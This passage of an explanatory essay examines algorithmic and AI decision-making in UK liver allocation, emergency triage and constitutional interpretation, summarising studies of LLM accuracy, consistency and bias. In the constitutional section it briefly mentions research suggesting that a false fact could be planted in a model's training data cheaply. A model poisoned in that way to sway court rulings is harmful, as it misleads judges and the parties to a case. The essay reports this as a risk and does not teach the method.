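The developers' main defence is that fewer people died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that after the scheme began, mortality on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplantation did not worsen. The paper compares the periods before and after the launch, when the country also moved from regional to national sharing of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing, better prediction of urgency, or both. They add that the paper discusses the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

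Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since, so it was higher in at least one period. The pandemic, which temporarily closed four centres to adult transplants, may account for some of this.

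The scheme also equalised death rates on the waiting list across age groups by moving livers from younger patients to older ones. That result is defensible if fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait, but harder to defend if we count the years of life lost, or the years a young adult spends too ill to work or start a family.

### The fault that affected cancer patients

A second problem was plainly a mistake. If a tumour was added to the record of a patient without cancer and nothing else changed, the model predicted that the patient would live *longer* without a transplant. This lowered the expected benefit of a transplant, so the TBS rarely directed livers to cancer patients during its first three years.

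The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Neither model looked wrong on its own, and the error appeared only when someone ran patients through both and compared the results. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) used the error to argue for transparency.

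*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) defended the scheme. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, the paper argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The risk of recurrence might justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to a patient's record should make the patient appear healthier.

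The transplant service updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. A smaller error affected the ranking in September 2019, when an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in it. Staff removed the change about a week later. An error in a national formula affects every patient it ranks, but correcting the formula once fixes the error for all of them.

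### What a patient can learn, override or appeal

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. According to the Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues recount, her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the formula, and the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She then found an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had studied the score, and saw how heavily age counted. Patients can learn a good deal from such a calculator without following the mathematics, by changing one input and watching the result. But this one came from outside researchers, and the official policy lists the variables but not their weights. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking in a joint statement for the calculation to be peer reviewed and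 published (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025).

A surgeon can decline a liver but cannot redirect it to another patient, because a centre may accept a named offer only for the patient named. The surgeon's role is approval on the ladder of human control, and surgeons do withhold approval. Half of the livers offered to named patients needed at least two offers, and one patient received 34. Automation bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for the scheme's effects, but a surgeon who thinks a patient's score is too low cannot help that patient by refusing a liver.

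The score does not rank patients for livers from donors who die when their heart stops, as opposed to donors whose brain has stopped functioning. These livers go to a transplant centre, whose doctors may choose any suitable patient on its list. Such livers made up about a quarter of those transplanted in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose when patients are in their twenties or thirties. In *NLOS*, its response to the scheme's official review, the group calls this route a lifeline for some of them. But patients who receive these livers face roughly double the risk that the graft will fail.

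Patients could not appeal against their scores, according to the Financial Times. A national panel hears appeals from patients whom the usual criteria would keep off the transplant list, and it has approved about 80 percent of planned adult cases and 93 percent of super-urgent ones. But patients who join the planned list this way are still subject to the ranking.

### Changes since 2024

The service has changed some rules around the score. Patients whose long-term liver disease suddenly leads to organ failure now come ahead of everyone ranked by the score, a change the British Liver Trust (2024) announced in October 2024. Many of these patients are young adults, and 70 percent used to die within 28 days.

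The official review may lead to larger changes. Its draft of September 2025 proposed a needs-based score, PSC Support reports. The draft also recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, offer a score calculator and introduce appeals about priority. The present score already measures mostly need, so moving to a needs-based score would be a smaller change than the name suggests. The draft would expand the definition of need beyond the risk of death to include quality of life, but it acknowledged that there are few validated tools for measuring quality of life.

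These proposals had not replaced the TBS by the end of 2025, and the October 2025 policy still ranks patients by it. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out any required changes. PSC Support has reason to worry about delay, because the draft found that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

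### Asking a language model to choose

People can argue about the five-year limit because somebody chose it and wrote it down. An LLM that picks between two patients also gives some considerations more weight than others, but nobody has to specify those weights, and the user may not know them. The people surveyed in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* appeared to support using AI for such decisions, but their support is little evidence of which priorities a particular model will apply.

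In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tried to infer those priorities from the models' choices. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on dilemmas that other researchers had already given to people. Each dilemma involved one kidney and two patients. Companies have since released much stronger models, and real kidney allocation also depends on medical compatibility and logistics, but the experiments still help identify what to check in newer models.

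In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption before diagnosis and number of dependents. Each model compared 14 pairs of patients 60 times, and nine of the pairs differed in only one attribute. Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched the majority less reliably on dependents. Most people favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer.

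A second experiment showed the models' priorities more clearly by comparing every pair of eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. The 289 human participants tended to put age before drinking, but they could favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Some models applied a single attribute almost as an absolute rule. If a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who has one a month were in equal health, both DeepSeek models would choose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 would choose the older one. A hospital that switched from one of these models to another could therefore reverse its policy unintentionally.

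Models and people also diverged in dilemmas that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 percent of people usually agreed on who should get the organ, and the models made the same choice. When the attributes conflicted, the models gave more weight to expected years gained and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. A hospital that adopted such a model would therefore also adopt a view on whether a patient's working hours should matter. The models are not necessarily wrong where they disagree with the majority, and the participants came mainly from Western, educated populations.

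### Disagreement and indecision

Across the 14 pairs, people went against the human majority's choice 17.3 percent of the time, while models departed from their usual choices in only 0.2 to 6.2 percent of answers, depending on the model.

This comparison can mislead because it sets many different people against one model answering repeatedly, and one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would query a single system over and over, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters. They are right about deployment, but consistency is not itself a fault. The TBS also gives the same answer to the same inputs, and the variation among prosecutors in the train station survey was not a strength. The problem is that a doctor who sees only "Patient A" cannot tell whether nearly everyone would agree or a large minority would choose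 Patient B. A patient who wants to contest the choice lacks the same information.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, human participants used it across most of the dilemmas, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less often than people did. The researchers then tried other wordings for the undecided option, such as that both patients deserved the kidney, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. A coin flip can be a fair way to choose between claims that nobody can rank. The liver scheme uses a random draw to divide donors between two groups of patients.

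The researchers next tried to teach indecision by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They used four smaller open-weight models and decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 percent, and from 45 to 66 percent when a coin flip was also an option. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, predicting 78 percent of choices correctly without the coin flip and 64 percent with it.

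Fine-tuning made the models hesitate more often, but more than 60 percent of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had hesitated. Lu and colleagues' small model had a similar problem with waived punishment. The test may explain part of the failure, because the training examples described the patients but not the person judging them, and two people can disagree about whether the same pair is a close call. A system that reported how people had divided over similar cases might be more useful than one that tried to predict when a single person would hesitate.

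A formula can also hide how close a decision was. The liver scheme calculates each TBS to five decimal places, and if two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number ranks first. The score is measured in days, so the last decimal place represents less than a second of predicted life. No survival model is that precise, but a ranked list places one patient above the other whether their scores differ by a second or a year.

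## Sorting patients in an emergency

Emergency departments sort patients much more coarsely than the liver scheme does. Many use the Emergency Severity Index, which has only five levels. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, level 1 is for the most urgent patients, such as those with an immediately life-threatening condition, and level 5 is for minor injuries and illnesses. The level affects how soon a doctor examines the patient and tests and treatment begin.

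A nurse usually assigns the triage level within minutes of the patient's arrival, when time and information are most limited, as ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* notes. The nurse knows the patient's age and main complaint, measures vital signs such as pulse, temperature and blood oxygen, and can see whether the patient looks ill. Blood tests and scans come later, and some patients are too unwell to describe their medical history.

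### Two errors with different costs

*Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and *over-triage* means rating them as more urgent. An under-triaged stroke patient may sit in the waiting room while brain tissue dies, whereas over-triaging a patient with a sprained ankle takes a bed and a doctor's time from somebody sicker. Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, describe over-triage as generally the safer error.

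How cautious a nurse should be depends on how much safer it is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, *U* the harm of missing one and *O* the harm of a false alarm. Rating the patient as urgent does less expected harm when

*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which is the same as *p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the nurse should rate anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of an emergency as urgent. This policy is right even though about 19 in 20 patients just above the threshold will be false alarms. The ratio can change during a shift, because a false alarm delays more people when the department is full. If a missed emergency is then only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

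Trained people often disagree about a patient's triage level. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the levels assigned in about 1,500 children's cases. Nurses matched the physicians in 53 percent of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76 percent, and Grok 3 in 47 percent. Physicians are an imperfect standard too. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, six emergency physicians rated 26 written cases on which other raters had already disagreed, and all six agreed on only nine.

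### A tool that recommends a level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The tool is a statistical model, not an LLM, and each hospital has its own version trained on local data.

The nurse records the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems, as usual. The model uses these facts to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department, and admission to hospital for any reason.

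Thresholds turn the probabilities into a level. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman arrives short of breath, the model estimates a 9 percent chance that she will need critical care, and the hospital's threshold for level 2 is 5 percent. The tool recommends level 2, even though she probably won't need critical care. When the hospital sets the threshold, it decides how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one emergency.

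The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts raised or lowered the patient's estimated risk. The nurse may ignore it when assigning a triage level, so the tool is on the advice rung of the ladder of human control.

The outcomes a triage model is trained to predict, its *target variables*, don't quite match urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and then go home the same evening. The hospital's records would show no intensive care, surgery or admission, so a model trained on those outcomes could learn to rate such patients too low. A nurse who knows how dangerous an allergic reaction can be should overrule the low rating.

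Nurses who overrule an algorithm can also introduce unfairness. Romero Milà, Coggan and their co-authors compared nurses' ratings with an algorithm's and found racial and ethnic disparities at every site. The disparities were concentrated among patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, where nurses raised the rating more often for white patients than for Black and Hispanic patients with comparable presentations. Among patients whom both rated as high-risk, the gap was small or absent. The researchers project that algorithmic advice could narrow the disparities with little effect on patient flow. However, a nurse may also have seen something that was missing from the algorithm's data.

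### Results in three emergency departments

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared about 175,000 visits in the six months before and after each department introduced the tool. The shares below come from the counts that Levin and colleagues report.

| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
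| 1 or 2 (high urgency) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 (low urgency) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Level 3 patients often wait longest because they are not sick enough to go first but too sick for the fast track for minor cases, so moving some of them to other levels can save time. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes after the tool was introduced, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses also identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, although a shift towards less urgent levels could have led to more missed emergencies. High-urgency patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

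The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), while the number at levels 4 and 5 rose by more than 12,000. Part of that rise may be more people coming in with minor complaints, especially as the earliest comparison period was during the pandemic winter of 2020–21, but that would not explain why the number at level 3 fell by about 4,500.

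Nurses told the researchers whether they agreed with each recommendation. Those who often agreed with the tool generally did better than it did alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. Taylor and colleagues caution that the nurses who often agreed may just have been better nurses, who could tell when the tool was right, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree more. The researchers did not follow patients after the emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether the new ratings saved lives.

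Levin and colleagues then estimated the tool's financial value. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million as visits grew by 9.6 percent, without extra staff or rooms. The operating margin rises by $12.6 million if most of a hospital's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. For a busy department that becomes 5 percent more efficient, the tool is worth at most $66.02 per visit under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second.

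The first assumption seems more realistic for a department that must keep staff on duty all night anyway. But the $12.6 million is the hospital's income from all the additional visits, some of which might have happened without the tool, and it doesn't measure patients' health. Some of the paper's authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

Other hospitals have tested or introduced similar systems. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a test on 46,912 visits to six departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in autumn 2024. Nurses predicted at triage which patients would be admitted and were right 81.6 percent of the time, while a model was right 85.4 percent of the time. The model correctly identified 70.8 percent of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8 percent for the nurses. By summer 2025, nine pilot departments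 in Shanghai were using a system that recommends a triage level, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*.

There is much less evidence that AI triage improves patients' health. In *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found only six studies that met their criteria, mostly from single hospitals, and listed patient outcomes among the main gaps in the research.

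### Diagnosis from the record

In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which an LLM made better diagnoses than doctors in real emergency cases. The study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 (a model from December 2024) and two experienced internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

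| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded in 51 of the 76 cases and the two physicians in 42 and 38. The blinding worked, since the graders nearly always answered "can't tell" when asked whether a list came from a human. But the sample was small and came from one leading hospital. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* notes that the study does not analyse which patients the model got wrong, so the model's errors might be concentrated among the elderly or people who speak little English.

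This was a test of diagnosis, which is not a triage nurse's job. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the sample included only patients admitted to the hospital, so the model never had to recognise somebody who could safely wait or go home. It also reports that the triage record given to the model already included the nurse's notes and assigned urgency level, and that the physicians the model outperformed were neither emergency physicians nor emergency nurses.

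A correct diagnosis is neither necessary nor sufficient for good triage. A nurse who cannot tell a heart attack from a blood clot in the lung can still send the patient straight in, and "asthma" is the right diagnosis both for someone who needs a new inhaler and for someone who is about to stop breathing. A smaller experiment in the same paper came closer to testing triage. It measured what share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on lists of possible diagnoses based on the first information about 18 practice cases. The related model o1-preview included a median of 92 percent, which was not significantly better than the physicians' result.

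Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, note that emergency decisions often depend on triage and immediate treatment rather than diagnostic accuracy, and ask for prospective trials, which would follow new patients as the system is used. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1, so the diagnostic scores are probably out of date. Even a better model would need a trial, because the study did not test what happens when a nurse or doctor acts on the output.

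### Chatbots that tell patients where to go

A study two months earlier had suggested the opposite. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The chatbot had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race, sex and other details, which produced 960 answers.

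The headline result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), comes from only two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in 128 additional answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Across all six conditions, the rate was 17 percent.

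The asthma failure is still serious. In the version with test results, a 36-year-old had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the results pointed to impending respiratory failure. The chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy told Digital Health, in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, that the chatbot did well in textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

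It also made the opposite error, recommending something more urgent in 64.8 percent of cases where the patient should have stayed at home. That rose to 95.3 percent when it had no test results or vital signs.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 questions to OpenEvidence, a system for doctors that searches the medical literature before answering. It under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies and over-triaged 68.0 percent of the cases that could stay at home. It did not choose a level in 65 answers, all about less urgent patients described only by their symptoms. It missed 25 percent of emergencies when given only symptoms, and none when it also had test results. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite pattern for ketoacidosis, missing no cases when given only symptoms but 5 of 16 when it also had laboratory values,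 some of which looked reassuring.

### Why the results differ

The Boston test and the ChatGPT Health test used different models. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, which is not OpenAI's strongest model. But much of the difference in results comes from the task. In one of its wrong answers on ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health wrote that the pattern was "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis". That would have counted as a success in Boston, where the model only had to name the disease, but ChatGPT Health failed because it then advised the patient to wait.

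The format of the question also affects the advice models give. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models an asthma case of their own and asked them either to choose a letter or to answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 answers when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 answers when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

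They then ran the original 60 cases, without the variations in race and other details, through six models, including GPT-5.4. With the original wording, the models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 answers about emergencies (17 percent), all for the asthma patient without test results. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four cases. This time free answers did worse, and the graders counted half of them as under-triage. Each of those told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category.

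Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the scale accounts for much of the measured failure, and that a real chatbot could ask the follow-up questions the test prohibited. They are right that 51.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often current models miss emergencies. But for someone whose breathing is failing, advice to seek care "today" is different from advice to seek it "now", so part of the free-text failure may be real.

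### Too few ventilators

In ordinary triage, medical staff decide whom to treat first, on the assumption that everyone will eventually get treatment. If there aren't enough ventilators for the patients who need them, staff have to decide whom to save. Many hospitals had to prepare for that choice during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Suppose three patients need the last ventilator. The probabilities are invented.

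| Patient | Survives with it | Survives without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 20 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Ben, 60 | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| Carla, 82 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

Anna has the most urgent need, because she will certainly die without the ventilator. Ben is the most likely to survive with it. Giving it to Carla saves the most lives, since on average 1.10 of the three would survive, compared with 0.90 if Ben gets it and 0.75 if Anna does. If we count years of life instead, and Anna would live another 60 years if they survived, Ben 20 and Carla 6, then Anna comes first again, with an expected gain of 12 years against 7 for Ben and 3.3 for Carla. Someone who thinks all three have an equal claim could draw lots.

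As with allocating livers, a more accurate model would not settle which of these aims to pursue. The triage tool described above would be little help here because it would probably put all three patients at level 1 or 2.

Predictions are also weaker in a crisis. In normal times almost everyone who needs a ventilator gets one, so hospitals have few records of how such patients fare without it, and they have no records for a new disease. Past decisions can also distort the data. If doctors used to stop treatment early for patients with a certain disability, a model trained on those records would predict that these patients usually die and could recommend denying them ventilators.

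When ventilators are scarce, a hospital may also have to decide whether to take one from a patient who is already using it. If Carla arrived an hour after Anna and had a better chance of survival, a rule that always maximises survivors would move the ventilator to Carla, and Anna would die. Many people see a moral difference between taking a ventilator from a patient and never giving her one. A hospital that uses software to rank patients should decide beforehand whether to allow such transfers, because otherwise one may happen by default when the software updates its ranking.

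### Checking a recommendation in minutes

A nurse who has five minutes for each patient when 12 arrive in an hour has two minutes when 30 do, which leaves less time to check an AI's recommendation. Crowding also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a wrongly rated patient will wait longer.

Most of the evidence that could expose an error arrives after triage. In Boston, the better of the two physicians found the right diagnosis in 55 percent of cases from the triage record and in 79 percent by the time of admission. A triage nurse has roughly the same facts as the software and no time to look for more, but can see the patient and may notice grey skin or confusion that nobody has typed in. The nurse's few seconds are probably better spent looking for such signs than rechecking the software's calculation.

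LLMs may not reliably show which of their triage recommendations are doubtful. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a test in which each chatbot rated its confidence in its triage decisions. The chatbots gave high confidence in 95.6 percent of all ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. A nurse who checked only the uncertain cases would have missed all 23 errors.

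Some safeguards make it harder for staff to disagree with software. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a system for sorting victims of a chemical accident. The nurse makes the final decision, but has to give a reason when disagreeing with the software and not when agreeing. Those reasons would be valuable in a later review, but when dozens of people are waiting, the requirement gives a hurried nurse an incentive to agree.

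Staff also notice over-triage sooner than under-triage. A doctor sees an over-triaged patient early and can correct the rating, but an under-triaged patient goes back to the waiting room, where the mistake may remain hidden until the patient collapses or complains. Nurses can reduce this danger by reassessing people who are waiting, and software could help them choose whom to see again. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the *Science* study, suggests in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that a system could scan patients' records in the background for missed diagnoses. If it raised a false alarm, a nurse could find out by walking to the waiting room and checking the patient.

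## Deciding whether a law is constitutional

A court that finds a law unconstitutional can strike it down. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024) outlines the Italian procedure. A judge hearing an ordinary case refers the question to the Constitutional Court, where an applicant challenges the law and the state may defend it. The Court then upholds the challenge in full or in part, rejects it, or declares it inadmissible for procedural reasons.

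Constitutional review is the hardest of the four kinds of decision to score, because no later event shows whether a ruling was right. Constitutions are often worded broadly. The US Constitution promises "the equal protection of the laws" but does not say how that applies to university admissions. Judges also disagree about how to read such words. *Originalists* ask what the words meant to the public when they became law, while *living constitutionalists* let their application develop as society changes. Other judges put past rulings first, or defer to the legislature unless a law is clearly invalid. Yet a ruling binds everyone, and in the United States only a later ruling or a constitutional amendment can reverse it.

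Even a clause that looks precise can mean different things under different methods of interpretation. The Third Amendment says that no soldier may be quartered in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked two LLMs whether the amendment stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. The models gave opposite answers, and a lawyer could defend either one. ChatGPT answered no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion.

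### Five tasks

AI could do several jobs in a constitutional court, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Task | What the AI system produces | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | Labels or a shortlist | Read a sample of the cases it left out |
| Finding precedent | Earlier rulings and summaries of them | Open the rulings |
| Testing what words meant | Evidence of how people used a word | Compare it with texts from the period |
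| Drafting | The text of an opinion | Compare it with the file and the judge's own reasons |
| Proposing an outcome | A yes or no, with arguments | No agreed standard exists |

### Selecting cases in Colombia

Colombia's Constitutional Court already uses AI to help select cases. Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a procedure called a *tutela*, and the judge has ten days to decide. Every decision then goes to the Court, which may review it. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that the Court received more than 620,000 files in 2019, or about 12,000 a week.

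Law students help summarise the files, and each month two justices, drawn by lot, choose which cases the Court will review. They have almost complete discretion, and nobody has a right to have a case selected or to appeal against the choice. After allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence selection, the Court adopted guiding criteria in 2015, such as a novel subject, disregard of the Court's precedents, or an urgent need to protect somebody's rights.

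The Court's AI system, PretorIA, labels each decision with categories that staff have defined. Staff can then search by category, read a summary sheet for each case and see which problems recur. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026) reports that PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day. The original plan was for a decision-making tool, but PretorIA now works as a trained search engine, and people still review each case and make the selection.

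Labels can still affect which cases get attention. The Court looks for novel subjects, but a system that detects predefined categories may have no label for a new kind of problem. The chance that anyone notices such a case then depends on how carefully the students read files that no search returns. The Court could measure the risk of missing such cases by having justices read a random sample of those files.

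Claims about speed also call for caution. The Oxford institute credits Prometea, the Argentine system that inspired PretorIA, with cutting the selection of urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui link the two-minute claim to what was apparently a trial on 2,016 decisions that ended in January 2019, before anyone had started to build PretorIA. They found that publicity repeatedly described a finished system when the Court was still exploring the idea.

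### Finding precedent and drafting

Judges often receive more pages than they can read, so they skim or rely on clerks' summaries. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, consider summarising one of the best uses of LLMs, provided somebody checks the details. Bignotti and Camassa tested this by having the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo extract each side's arguments from 17 Italian rulings. The model did well overall, usually finding all the constitutional articles that the parties cited. But it invented plausible arguments in two cases and completely misrepresented the applicant's position in another. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and a judge can catch them by checking the output against the ruling.

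A draft opinion is riskier because it comes with an outcome. A judge who asks for one before making up her mind may adopt the model's choice of method without noticing that there was a choice. Coan and Surden advise judges to ask instead for several competing views and the assumptions behind each. But judges are under pressure to save time. One of twenty Colombian judges who tried Microsoft Copilot told reporters that she now issued 20 rulings a week. Colombia's Constitutional Court, in ruling T-323 of 2024, allowed judges to use ChatGPT in drafting if it does not replace their own reasoning.

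### Evidence of what words meant

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not settle the question, so he and his clerk asked ChatGPT, as he recalled at a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School. Newsom is a textualist, meaning he looks for the ordinary meaning of a legal text. Most originalists read the Constitution in a similar way, so his experiment matters for constitutional review too.

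Newsom argues that LLMs learn from a huge range of everyday writing, take context into account and are easy to use. He also thinks they are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least if the judge records the prompts. Supporters have reason to worry about manipulation. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". Pruss and Allen (2025), who oppose using LLMs in this way in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, say the judge cherry-picked definitions, and cite two later textualist analyses that reached the opposite result. An outside source of evidence that made such choices harder could restrain partisan judges of any party.

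Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tried to make this evidence more rigorous. They ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they thought a spread of answers was more informative than a single "best" one. They asked whether a bus, a bicycle and other objects were "vehicles", and compared the answers with a survey of more than 2,800 people. After trying several prompts, they settled on asking the model to estimate how many of the survey's participants would call each object a vehicle. They judged the match good enough to inspire some confidence. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique, finds that other supporters broadly reach the same "good enough" conclusion.

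A model's reading of a constitution is harder to check, because nobody can survey the readers of 1791. A model trained mostly on modern writing may give an old word its modern sense. Historians can compare the output with documents from the period, but then the evidence comes from the documents, which the model helps to search.

Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, tested whether models read consistently enough to stand in for an ordinary reader. She put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. The same product could give a different answer to the same question a few months later. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour in the world, could also affect a model's answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen concluded that the models fail her "ordinary reader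 test". She also cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, which would be a risk if litigants knew which model a court used.

Harvard's account gives no figure for how often the answers changed. People's answers also shift with the wording of a question. Joel Erickson, who helped design the experiment, noted that it asked models for the final answer, whereas Newsom had asked more generally what "landscaping" means. He wants to test general questions too, but expects similar inconsistencies.

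*Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found LLMs' readings of legal texts unstable and out of step with human judgments. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues warn in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the design of chatbots invites both accidental misuse and deliberate abuse by people interpreting the law. Scher (2026) found that ChatGPT's assessments differed from a court's determinations half the time, though this cannot show which of them read the text better. Scher also objects that, however accurate the LLM is, a judge who consults it privately may be engaging in improper *ex parte* communication, meaning contact about a case that the parties have no chance to answer.

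### Could perfect evidence settle a case?

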